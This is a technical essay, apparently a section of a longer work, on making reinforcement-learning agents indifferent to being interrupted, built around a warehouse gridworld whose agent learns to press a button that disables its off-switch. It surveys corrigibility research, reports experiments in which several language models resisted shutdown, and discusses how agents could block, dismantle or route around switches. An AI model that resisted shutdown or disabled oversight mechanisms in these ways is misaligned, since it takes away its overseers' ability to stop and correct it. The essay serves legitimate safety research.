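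The cut-off treatment works only if the program can estimate V(s′) well, which requires training runs in which the agent gets past the tile. If the tile stopped every agent that stepped on it, the estimate would be a guess about a part of the corridor the agent had never crossed.

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes a similar rule, under which training after an interruption proceeds as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. Riedl and Harrison propose generating the missing rewards instead of estimating them. In their scheme, pressing the button connects the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation of the same task, where it keeps earning reward while a person takes over the real robot. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes is also likely to bias what the agent learns. For instance, if people mostly stopped a robot just before a collision,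 deleting those episodes would remove much of the evidence that its route was dangerous.

In the original warehouse, the episode continues while the agent is stuck, so the question of whether it ended or was cut off arises only at the 100-step limit. Treating that limit as a cut-off makes interruption look worse to the agent. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent gets stuck after four steps, the remaining 96 steps are worth about −62 when the limit counts as an end. When it counts as a cut-off, the agent's estimate approaches the value of waiting forever, −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. To make the agent indifferent, the program has to treat the interruption itself as a cut-off.

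### What competence implies about the world model

The last step of the argument, from competence to a world model, has a mathematical proof behind it. *General agents contain world models* considers agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of sub-goals such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices alone then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

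$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent something like a bet. In a warehouse where the tile holds the agent only for a while, a researcher could give it the goal of stepping onto the tile many times, with two ways to succeed. The agent can start with one action and then must get stuck at most k times, or start with another and then must get stuck more than k times. A competent agent starts with the action whose condition is more likely to be met. By varying k, the researcher can find where the agent's choice flips and so estimate how often the tile interrupts it.

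With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for the warehouse's interruption probability of 0.5 is about 7.5 percentage points. For an interruption probability of 1%, it is about 1.5 points, so the guarantee is compatible with a model in which interruptions never happen. The paper acknowledges that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. Riedl and Harrison similarly expect a learned transition model to treat the sudden jumps caused by their scheme as noise, as long as interruptions are infrequent.

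The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal bound useless, but the recovered model's average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions when δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could choose between the two sides of each bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences of sub-goals, are enough for non-random agents that see the full state.

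The proof for partly hidden environments uses goals that refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to observe that it has. This limits what the result implies about an off-switch that the agent can't see. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The agent's competence would then imply nothing about whether it had modeled a hidden switch.

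Both papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent interruption violates this assumption because the agent stays stuck and can't step onto the tile again. The theorems could apply to a robot that people regularly stop and restart, but not directly to one they shut down permanently.

Most agents also pursue far fewer goals than the theorems require, and the warehouse agent has only one. If it presses the button, an observer who assumes it acts optimally can conclude that the interruption probability is above roughly 4.2%, but pressing the button would be optimal at both 5% and 95%. *General agents contain world models* proves that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from an optimal policy for goals that the agent must achieve on its next step.

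When interruptions take the form of overrides, capable agents must model them only if capability includes doing well despite them. The Q-learning agent in Langlois and Everitt's experiment kept choosing an action that the supervisor always blocked. It was not competent judged by what actually happened, so the theorems would not apply to it. If it were judged in a world without the supervisor, it would be optimal, but the theorems would then guarantee only that it had a model of that world.

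Even where the theorems apply, they don't help locate the model, because the procedure doesn't examine the network's internals. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The procedure can miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example in an agent that predicts its environment well but plans badly.

### The dispute over shutdown aversion

Researchers also disagree about whether training is likely to produce agents that resist shutdown. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, give the usual reason for expecting it: an AI system that seeks power will avoid shutdown on nearly any definition of power, because it has no power if it can't act. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this kind of argument combines the claim that staying in operation would help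 an agent achieve many different goals with the claim that agents will therefore try to stay in operation. The second claim doesn't follow if the agent has other goals that count against it, just as the usefulness of money for many goals isn't a sufficient reason to rob a bank.

This objection is stronger for language models, which learn about human values from enormous amounts of text, than for narrow planners. The warehouse agent has a single reward and nothing to weigh against it. If interruptions count as lost reward in training, disabling the switch is the best policy.

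Thorstad's other paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises two formal arguments. Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent that can shut itself down in a situation it never met in training. They assumed it was equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training behaviour. If shutdown is the agent's best option under one reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can keep returning to makes another option better, provided the agent cares enough about the future. When there are many such states, most of the reward functions that fit its training behaviour will lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

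Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because networks generalise from features of familiar situations. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right, but a planner that has learned to unlock doors and go around lava may also generalise by treating an unfamiliar off-switch as another obstacle.

The other argument is a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. The theorem assumes that the agent has no preference about interfering with the button for its own sake. Thorstad replies that a human request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and that an agent that respects human preferences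 would not be indifferent to defying the request. This reply does not apply to the warehouse, where the tile interrupts at random and so carries no information about what anyone wants.

The experimental evidence comes from language models. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour. These models read about the shutdown in their instructions, so the results provide little evidence about what a planner would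 learn from losing reward.

Gunter and colleagues ask instead whether an agent that already accepts shutdown will keep accepting it when its environment changes slightly. The policy is fixed by then, so it no longer matters whether an interruption is described as an override or as a transition. They prove that if every nearly optimal policy in the original environment shuts down within N steps on average, then policies close enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar environment will shut down within N + 1 steps on average. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be left. If a change to the environment creates such a state, an agent that used to shut down may never do so, however small the change.

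## Where the end of an episode is stored in different planners

An agent's design determines which component could hold a model of its interruption, even when training gives the agent reason to learn one. AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 all learn from looking ahead, but they differ in how they predict the next state and how they register that an episode is over. The last row of the table shows where each would have to store the halt on the warehouse's interruption tile. That row assumes that the training program records the actions the agent chose, so that the halt shows up in the data.

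| | AlphaZero | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state comes from | The rules of the game | A learned function | A learned recurrent model |
| End of an episode | The rules of the game | No marker; the value should stay constant | Continuation flag |
| Chooses actions by | Tree search | Tree search | A policy network, without search |
| Halt on the tile | Simulator code and the network's value | Learned function and value | Recurrent model and value |

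### AlphaZero: the rules end the game

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero. Its network computes two outputs from a position s:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here **p** is the policy prior and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes how the search uses them. Each simulation follows a sequence of moves to some depth, evaluates the position there with the network and passes that estimate back up the tree, which changes the moves that later simulations try. After many simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

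*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the rules of the game determine the position after each move, which moves are legal and when the game ends. When a branch of the search reaches checkmate, the search stops there and takes the score from the rules instead of the network. The network therefore has to anticipate endings, for example by giving a value near −1 to a position where the player cannot avoid checkmate, but it doesn't need to recognise a finished game.

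AlphaZero adapted to the warehouse would need a simulator with a rule for the interruption tile. That rule would be a complete mechanism model in ordinary code, which an engineer could read and delete without interpretability methods. But the network's value estimates would also reflect the interruption. If a branch stops after three steps, just before the tile, the search uses the network's value for that cell. With accurate training, this is −28.5 + 3 = −25.5, compared with 46 if the tile were harmless. An engineer who deleted the rule would still get −25.5 from every branch that stopped just before the tile, until further training corrected the network.

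### MuZero: the search runs past the end

MuZero replaces the rules with the three learned functions introduced earlier: the representation function h, which encodes the observations, the dynamics function g, which simulates a step, and the prediction function f, which gives a policy prior and a value. Schrittwieser and colleagues train the three together. The training program takes a stretch of recorded experience, gives the observations at its start to h, and then applies g to the next K recorded actions. This is an *unroll*. At every step the program penalises errors in three predictions:

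$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( E_k^{\text{reward}} + E_k^{\text{value}} + E_k^{\text{policy}} \right) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Each E is the error of one prediction after k steps. The targets are the observed reward, the return the agent went on to earn (partly estimated in long games) and the policy the search produced. The last term keeps the network's weights small. K was 5 in all the paper's experiments. The loss doesn't include the next observation, and the internal states don't have to match the true state of the environment.

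MuZero has no output that marks the end of an episode, so its search can go on simulating moves after checkmate. Training therefore treats final states as *absorbing*, meaning that the agent stays in the same state whatever it does, and the network should keep predicting the same value.

A permanent interruption resembles the end of an episode, because a warehouse agent's actions change nothing once it has reached the goal or while the tile is holding it. The two cases differ only in reward, since the agent earns nothing more after reaching the goal but loses a point per step until step 100 while the tile holds it. A MuZero network might therefore represent the halt by reusing what it has learned about finished episodes, although this is only a conjecture.

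Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what MuZero predicts beyond the end of a game. They trained MuZero with an extra decoder network that turns internal states back into pictures of the board. In one search tree from the game Gomoku, Black had already won with five stones in a row when the search simulated a further move that gave White five in a row as well. The extra move did not affect the predicted value, which still favoured Black. The decoded pictures of such *beyond-terminal* states were blurry.

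The researchers then took 500 games from late in training, used g to simulate each one from its first move to 100 moves past its end, and compared the predicted values with the real result. The values stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end, although training had used unrolls of only five steps. States past the end of the game were also common in the search tree, and their share grew as a game approached its end and as the researchers allowed more simulations.

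So the network keeps predicting the right winner after its picture of the board has degraded. It is less clear whether the network also represents that the game is over, because a value near 1 could mean either a finished win or an unfinished position in which the win is certain. The Gomoku agent played slightly better with the decoder than without it, but training the decoder pushes the internal states to retain the board, so an ordinary MuZero network might retain less.

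The interruption tile poses another problem because it works by chance. In the original MuZero, g returns a single next state for each state and action, so one internal state has to stand for both outcomes. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work, and a later extension of MuZero handles them. If the original version minimises squared errors, its best predictions are averages. Suppose the agent steps onto the tile on the fourth of its seven steps. On the seventh step it either reaches the goal or is still stuck, so the predicted reward for that step is

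0.5 × (50 − 1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 24.

The predicted value after that step is −46.5, the average of 0 for a finished agent and −93 for a stuck one. With −1 for each of the first six steps, the total is −6 + 24 − 46.5 = −28.5, the correct value of the direct route. The model would get the right answer by simulating an agent that is half finished and half stuck. A probe trained on real stuck agents might give a confusing reading on that simulated state.

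### What a model trained on value can leave out

A planner doesn't need an accurate picture of its environment if a simpler model leads to the same values. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this precise with the Bellman update, which combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')] \right].$$

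Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a function. Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it to learn such a model, and uses this principle to explain MuZero's success. The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that these models can ignore aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

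The patch of glue described earlier shows what this could mean for an off-switch. The glue holds the agent for 71 or 72 steps before releasing it, and gives the direct route the same value as the interruption tile does. A five-step unroll from the start of the route covers the step onto the tile and one more. With either device, all five rewards are −1, and the average values are the same: −24.5 on the tile and −23.5 one step later. An unroll reaches the goal only if it starts at least two steps into the route. The average reward at the goal is 24 with the interruption tile and −1 with the glue.

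If the goal were at least five steps beyond the tile, a five-step unroll starting before the tile would not reach it. If the glue's duration were also adjusted to match, a model trained only on value and reward could simulate the step onto either device in the same way. A researcher might find no separate trace of whether the hold is permanent, because the model would never have needed one. MuZero's policy targets could still separate the two devices, because an agent that gets past the interruption tile has one clearly best move, while a stuck agent has none.

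In the same way, a network can omit what the button does. To predict value, it only needs to encode that the corridor is worth −28.5 before the agent visits the button's cell and more afterwards. It could store this as a switch between "bad corridor" and "good corridor", without representing that the button disables anything. Value equivalence allows a network to drop such information but doesn't force it to.

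In practice, MuZero's models also fall short of value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards its model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew over longer ones, even for the agent's own behaviour and over horizons no longer than the unrolls used in training. They were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

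He and colleagues also ran the search without the policy prior, using random simulated play in place of the learned value function. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. They conclude that the policy prior both speeds up the search and steers it towards actions for which the model is accurate. Guei and colleagues found in Go that averaging over many simulated states can cancel some of the remaining errors.

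This suggests that a MuZero agent's model of its interruption could be poor because the agent avoids interruption. Once it has learned to press the button, it rarely steps onto an active tile. MuZero trains on a store of recent experience, so old interruptions eventually drop out of the store. If an edit sent the agent back into the corridor, the agent would rely on predictions that training had not corrected for a long time.

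The avoidance could also be stored in the policy prior, in which case the agent could produce it without planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained MuZero still played Atari games well when it chose actions from the prior alone.

### DreamerV3: a flag for the end

DreamerV3 has an explicit output for the end of an episode. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applied it to more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Its world model has six parts:

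$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{Encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{Dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{Reward predictor:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{Continue predictor:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
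\end{aligned}
$$

In these equations h_t is a recurrent state that carries information from earlier steps, not MuZero's function h. The encoder combines h_t with the current observation x_t to produce z_t. Imagined rollouts have no observations, so the model samples $\hat z_t$ from h_t alone. Sampling allows half of the imagined visits to the interruption tile to end with the agent stuck and half with it free, whereas the original MuZero would blend the two outcomes into one state.

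The *continuation flag* c_t is 1 if the episode goes on after the present step and 0 if it ends. The model learns to predict it from labels that the training program supplies, by logistic regression. The flag then affects two further networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates values. Both learn from imagined sequences of 16 states. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which applies the method to drones, gives the return for these sequences as

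$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[ (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda \right].$$

The number λ sets how much the return relies on the critic's next estimate, v_{t+1}, versus the longer imagined future. At the last imagined state, the return uses the critic's estimate for all later reward. The flag multiplies all reward after the present step, so if it is 0, the return is just r_t.

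In the version of the warehouse where the tile ends the episode immediately, an imagined step onto the tile returns −1 if the flag is 0 and −1 + 47 = 46 if it is 1, without discounting. The average is 22.5, and the three steps before the tile reduce it to 19.5 for the direct route. This is the value calculated earlier for interrupted episodes that the program labels as ended.

When DreamerV3 acts, however, it doesn't look ahead. The actor chooses each action from h_t and z_t, so the agent uses its world model for planning only during training. Overwriting the continuation flag in a finished agent would not change its behaviour until someone trained the actor on new imagined sequences. Changing h_t or z_t could alter the next action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced the successor, Dreamer 4, which also trains its behaviour in imagination.

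DreamerV3 appears to learn about endings early and reliably. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained it on a series of small grid tasks to find which of its components forget earlier tasks. While training kept replaying old experience, the continue predictor scored between 0.95 and 1.0 at identifying true final steps, from the earliest checkpoint onwards. The tasks were simple and had only three training runs each, so the result may not carry over to more complicated endings.

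In the same study, Nijjer had the agent imagine sequences from earlier tasks, scored them, and trained the actor to imitate the highest-scoring quarter. In one task with deadly lava, episodes lasted about 10 steps but the imagined sequences lasted 15, so in 99.7% of them the episode ended before the last step. The first scoring rule still counted rewards and values from after the end. The world model had never trained on such states, so their scores were noise. The ranking was therefore close to random, and in between 10% and 38% of the sequences that the actor imitated, the agent walked into the lava.

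DreamerV3's usual return avoids this error because the flag cuts off everything after the end. The model's activations beyond a predicted ending probably don't mean much. MuZero doesn't need the cutoff because its training covers steps past the end.

Nijjer's repair weights each imagined step by the probability that the sequence gets that far:

$$p_t = \prod_{k<t} c_k.$$

On longer tasks, weighting by survival alone ranked sequences that reached the goal below ones that wandered, because the wandering sequences' scores still included the critic's optimistic estimate of future reward. The final rule put sequences with enough predicted reward first and ordered the rest by survival-weighted score. In an offline test, it ranked the sequences perfectly on both kinds of task.

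### What the continuation flag leaves out

Nijjer's lava task ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the lava. The flag is 0 in both cases, and it would also be 0 if an interruption ended the episode. A probe that recovered the flag from the network's activations would therefore find a representation of endings in general. The predicted reward would distinguish reaching the goal from the other endings, but not an interruption from a failure with the same reward, such as falling into a pit when both give −1.

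Suppose a researcher forced the flag to 1 everywhere so that interruption no longer lowered the agent's imagined return. Reaching the goal would then no longer end an imagined episode either, and the return would include the critic's estimate for a state beyond the goal that the agent has never visited. To avoid this, the edit would have to apply only to endings caused by the off-switch, so the researcher would need to find whatever in h_t and z_t distinguishes those endings from others.

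In the original warehouse, the flag would not register the interruption, because Leike and colleagues don't end the episode when the agent gets stuck. Even if the flag dropped to 0 at the 100-step limit, it would do the same for an agent that had only wandered around. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor would have to represent the interruption instead, by predicting that "left" no longer moves the agent.

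The critic would encode much of the lost reward. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, 96 steps on the tile reduce the return by about 84 points. In an imagined sequence of 16 states that starts on the tile, predicted rewards account for at most about 15 of those points, so the critic has to account for the rest. If a researcher changed the predicted dynamics, the critic could still assign the tile a low value until it had trained on new imagined sequences.

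DreamerV3 is more likely than MuZero to keep a trace of the off-switch mechanism, because its decoder has to reproduce the observation. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that this makes all the information in the observation pass through the model's hidden state. The images of the warehouse show the agent failing to move and the tile disappearing when the agent presses the button, so the model has to represent both events whether or not they affect the reward.

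In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) tested how much this pressure contributes in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. DreamerV3 scored 14.5%, but a version without reconstruction scored only 3.2%, even though it still learned to predict rewards and continuation flags. Training the model to predict an internal encoding of the next observation raised the score to 16.2%, so the pressure doesn't have to come from pixels. These scores measure how well the agents played, which is only indirect evidence of what their models contained.

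Reconstruction also preserves only what the agent can observe. If an operator stopped the robot from another room, the picture would show the robot standing still but not what had stopped it. A model trained on such pictures could learn to predict the halt without representing its trigger.

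## Which change to the agent's model would make it indifferent to being stopped

A researcher who had found every part of a network that represents the off-switch would still have to decide how to change that representation. Several different changes would make the warehouse agent stop pressing the button, but some of them would leave it avoiding interruption in other ways, so watching the button presses isn't enough to choose among them.

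*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and no incentive to cause it. Any other agents it builds should also obey the button, and it should otherwise pursue its normal task. In the warehouse, the tile holds the agent whatever it had planned, so the first requirement is already met. The edit has to remove the incentives to prevent or cause an interruption while leaving the agent able to reach the goal.

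### Planning in a world without the stop mechanism

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a design that meets these aims by deliberately making the agent's model wrong. The agent chooses its actions in a modelled world that lacks the stop mechanism, called the planning world, then carries them out in the real world, which has the mechanism and is called the learning world. This design leaves the agent's goal unchanged, whereas the off-switch game relies on the agent being unsure what people value.

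An ordinary planner of this kind keeps a record o of what it has observed and done. From the record, a learning system builds a prediction function L, which approximates how the environment really behaves. The planner then finds the policy that earns the most reward in a world run by L, starting from the current state s. Call the action it picks π*(s). Holtman's stop-button agent adds a mode m, which is either "go" or "stop":

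$$\pi(o,s,m) = \begin{cases} \pi^*(s) & \text{if } m = \text{go} \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m = \text{stop} \end{cases}$$

The mode changes permanently to "stop" when someone presses the button, when the agent has run past a time limit, or when the total reward it expects in the planning world exceeds a set maximum. The maximum guards against a sudden jump in the agent's power.

The planning world has no mode. People in it can still press the button, and the agent can predict that they will, but its simulated actions keep working afterwards. The agent therefore gains nothing in this world by protecting itself from the button.

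In the warehouse, the design would treat being held by the tile as the "stop" mode. The planner would simulate walking across the tile, value the direct route at 43 and the detour at 37, and set off down the corridor, where the tile would stop it half the time.

Holtman argues that only the planner in the modelled world maximises the reward, and that world has no stop mechanism to remove. On this view, the objection that a clever enough agent would realise that the stop mechanism reduces its reward, and so remove it, confuses that planner with the agent in the real world. This argument is convincing for a system built in separate parts. But a trained network could represent the interruption accurately somewhere else, and an edit would have to prevent that representation from influencing the plan.

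### Indifference and paths to value

Holtman also gives a formal definition of indifference. Take a planning world p and a variable X in it, such as whether the tile stops the agent. Now replace the rule that determines X with some other rule D, and call the result q(D). The agent is indifferent to X if its expected total reward $\mathcal{U}$ stays the same for every possible replacement:

$$\mathcal{U}_p = \mathcal{U}_{q(D)} \quad \text{for all } D.$$

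The unedited warehouse agent fails this test. Its best plan is worth 37, but if the tile never stopped anyone according to D, its best plan would be worth 43.

Checking every possible rule would be impractical, so Holtman uses a condition that one can check on a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A variable is *not on a path to value* if no chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to a reward. If the agent's decisions affect a variable that is not on a path to value, the agent is indifferent to that variable.

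In the warehouse, the agent's choice of route determines whether it presses the button and whether it steps on the tile. Both affect whether the tile stops it, which affects the reward. The route also affects the reward through the number of steps. So "the button is pressed" and "the tile stops the agent" are both on a causal path from the choice of route to the reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a closely related result for problems with a single decision. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if it would matter to the agent whether it could choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else. Such an incentive is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to a reward.

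A missing path therefore guarantees there is no incentive, but the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. If the tile stopped the agent only 1% of the time, the diagram would look the same, yet the direct route would be worth 41.57 and the agent would leave the button alone. The method also requires someone to know the causal relationships in advance, which is a serious limitation when the model is a trained network.

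### Two edits to the warehouse agent

Two different edits to the agent's model of the warehouse make the agent walk straight down the corridor in the original warehouse. *Edit A* sets the modelled chance of interruption to 0. *Edit B* leaves that chance at 0.5 but makes the model predict that the tile will stay active after the agent presses the button. The direct route is worth 43 and the detour 37 under edit A, compared with −28.5 and −31.5 under edit B.

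The difference appears once the warehouse has a second corridor that has no interruption tile and takes 17 steps, so taking that corridor is worth 50 − 17 = 33.

| Agent's model | Direct route | Detour past button | Second corridor | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −28.5 | 37 | 33 | Detour past button |
| Edit A | 43 | 37 | 33 | Direct route |
| Edit B | −28.5 | −31.5 | 33 | Second corridor |

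Under edit B, the agent takes ten extra steps to avoid the tile. It is indifferent to the button but not to interruption. In the diagram, edit B removes the arrow from the button to the interruption but leaves the path from the choice of route through the interruption to the reward. Edit A removes that path as well.

Edit B would have to be repeated for every way of avoiding interruption that the agent could discover. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the same point about penalising an agent for pressing the button in a similar gridworld. The penalty works there, but in a richer environment people can't list every way to block a shutdown request, and the agent may find some that they missed.

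An incomplete version of edit A could also look successful. In the original warehouse, the agent stays away from the button if its modelled chance of interruption is below about 4.2%. If the button were only one step out of the way, the chance would have to be below about 0.7%. Reducing it from 50% to 2% would therefore keep the agent away from the button in the original layout but not in the second.

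Even a complete edit A doesn't guarantee that the agent never touches the button. If the button lay on its shortest route, the agent would step on it, since doing so would add no extra steps.

### Compensating the agent instead

An older approach leaves the model accurate and changes the reward. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI system next to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it misbehaves. If the system valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up, it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong achieves this by adjusting the utility of every outcome in which the explosives go off, so that the average utility of those outcomes equals that of the outcomes in which they don't.

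Soares and colleagues write this *utility indifference* for an agent that takes one action a before the button might be pressed and another afterwards. Let U_N be the utility of its normal task and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. Otherwise it receives U_S plus a correction:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

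The first term compensates the agent for what it would have earned without the press. The second cancels what it expects to earn by shutting down, so it doesn't gain from causing the press either. If the ordinary warehouse reward also applies after an interruption, an agent on the direct route earns 43 when it gets through and −100 when it doesn't, so the correction is 143. The direct route is then worth

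0.5 × 43 + 0.5 × (−100 + 143) = 43,

the same as under edit A.

The correction has to depend on what the agent has done. If every interrupted episode ended with a fixed total of c points, the agent would still press the button when c was below 31 and would prefer to be interrupted when c was above 43. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that a fixed reward makes an agent act as if an event were impossible, provided the agent can't influence the event's probability, but the warehouse agent can influence its probability of being interrupted.

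Soares and colleagues prove that, before the button press, an agent with the full correction acts exactly like a normal agent that believes nobody will press the button. This leads to strange behavior that they call "managing the news". Suppose the agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If it assumes that nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm appears to be worth 10.

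Holtman's planning world doesn't create this incentive. The arm would press the button there too, but the press would have no effect and the coin would still land tails half the time, so both options would be worth 5. If a researcher carried out edit A by deleting every simulated future that contains an interruption and averaging over the rest, that would reproduce the problem with the coin. The simulated agent should instead step on the tile and keep walking, whatever the tile does.

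Hudson proposes another change to the goal. The agent can refuse a shutdown request without penalty. Its new reward for each action is the total reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. In the warehouse, going straight is worth 43 if the agent refuses and 43 + δ if it accepts. The detour is worth only 37 or 37 + δ, so the agent goes straight and accepts. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and ignores all later rewards, so being stopped afterwards doesn't reduce its reward. This scheme requires an accurate prediction of what would happen without an interruption, but it doesn't require a false model.

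### Problems that indifference does not solve

Removing the agent's *direct* incentive to control its off-switch, which comes from the reward it loses when stopped, can leave *indirect* incentives. Holtman describes an agent that earns reward for making paperclips and considers threatening people to make them help. In the planning world the button does nothing, but people behave as they really would, and the agent may predict that they will give in more readily if it first blocks their access to the button. Something similar could happen in the warehouse without any threats. Suppose a worker always walks into the corridor to operate the switch, delaying the agent by eight steps, unless the agent has already disabled it. Under edit A the direct route would then be worth 35, and the agent would go back to taking the detour, which is worth 37.

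Holtman replies that supervisors should watch for such attempts and stop the agent in time. If the agent predicts that the supervisors will always succeed, it has no reason to try. This precaution is reasonable, but it relies on supervision that editing the agent's model was supposed to make less necessary.

The agent might also take the switch apart for materials. Holtman's paperclip maker is indifferent to the signal from its control terminal, but it could still make paperclips from the terminal's metal. The suggested remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a more accessible supply of scrap metal close by.

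To protect the agent's computer, Holtman also suggests capping the reward and installing sensors that trigger a penalty when anything comes too close. Suppose the penalty is 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering. A plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the sensors still has an expected penalty of twice that maximum gain, so it isn't worthwhile. The same arrangement could guard a switch. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties because the agent still has a reason to look for actions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Holtman acknowledges that a very large penalty could also lead the agent to spend resources building defences around the guarded area.

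An agent that plans as if it will never be stopped also doesn't prepare for being stopped. Carey and Everitt (2023) raise this objection to utility indifference in *Human Control*, and it applies equally to edit A. Suppose the warehouse agent is pushing a trolley and loses 20 extra points if it is stopped with the trolley in the corridor. It can avoid this loss by taking two steps to park the trolley first. Under edit A, parking lowers the value of the direct route from 43 to 41, so the agent never does it.

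Carey and Everitt discuss an alternative called *causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans both for being told to stop and for being allowed to continue, but treats the probability of each as something it can't influence. In the warehouse, this would mean modelling a 0.5 chance of interruption on every route. The direct route would be worth −28.5, the detour −31.5 and the second corridor −33.5, so the agent would still go straight. With the trolley, parking first would be worth

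0.5 × 41 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29.5,

compared with −38.5 for carrying on without parking, so the agent would also prepare. This seems a better target than edit A when a badly timed stop could do damage. However, it is a more delicate edit, because the network has to keep its model of what an interruption does and lose only the connection between its own actions and the chance of one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalises the idea by training agents on only those effects of their actions that travel along chosen causal paths.

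An indifferent agent also has no motive to preserve the switch. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower the agent's expected utility even slightly, the agent won't do it, however much damage the machines could cause if they kept running. Leaving them running lowers the utility the agent expects from shutting down, but the correction term rises by the same amount, so the expected total doesn't change. An agent with edit A would also have no reason to make the machines stop, since it never expects anyone to press the button.

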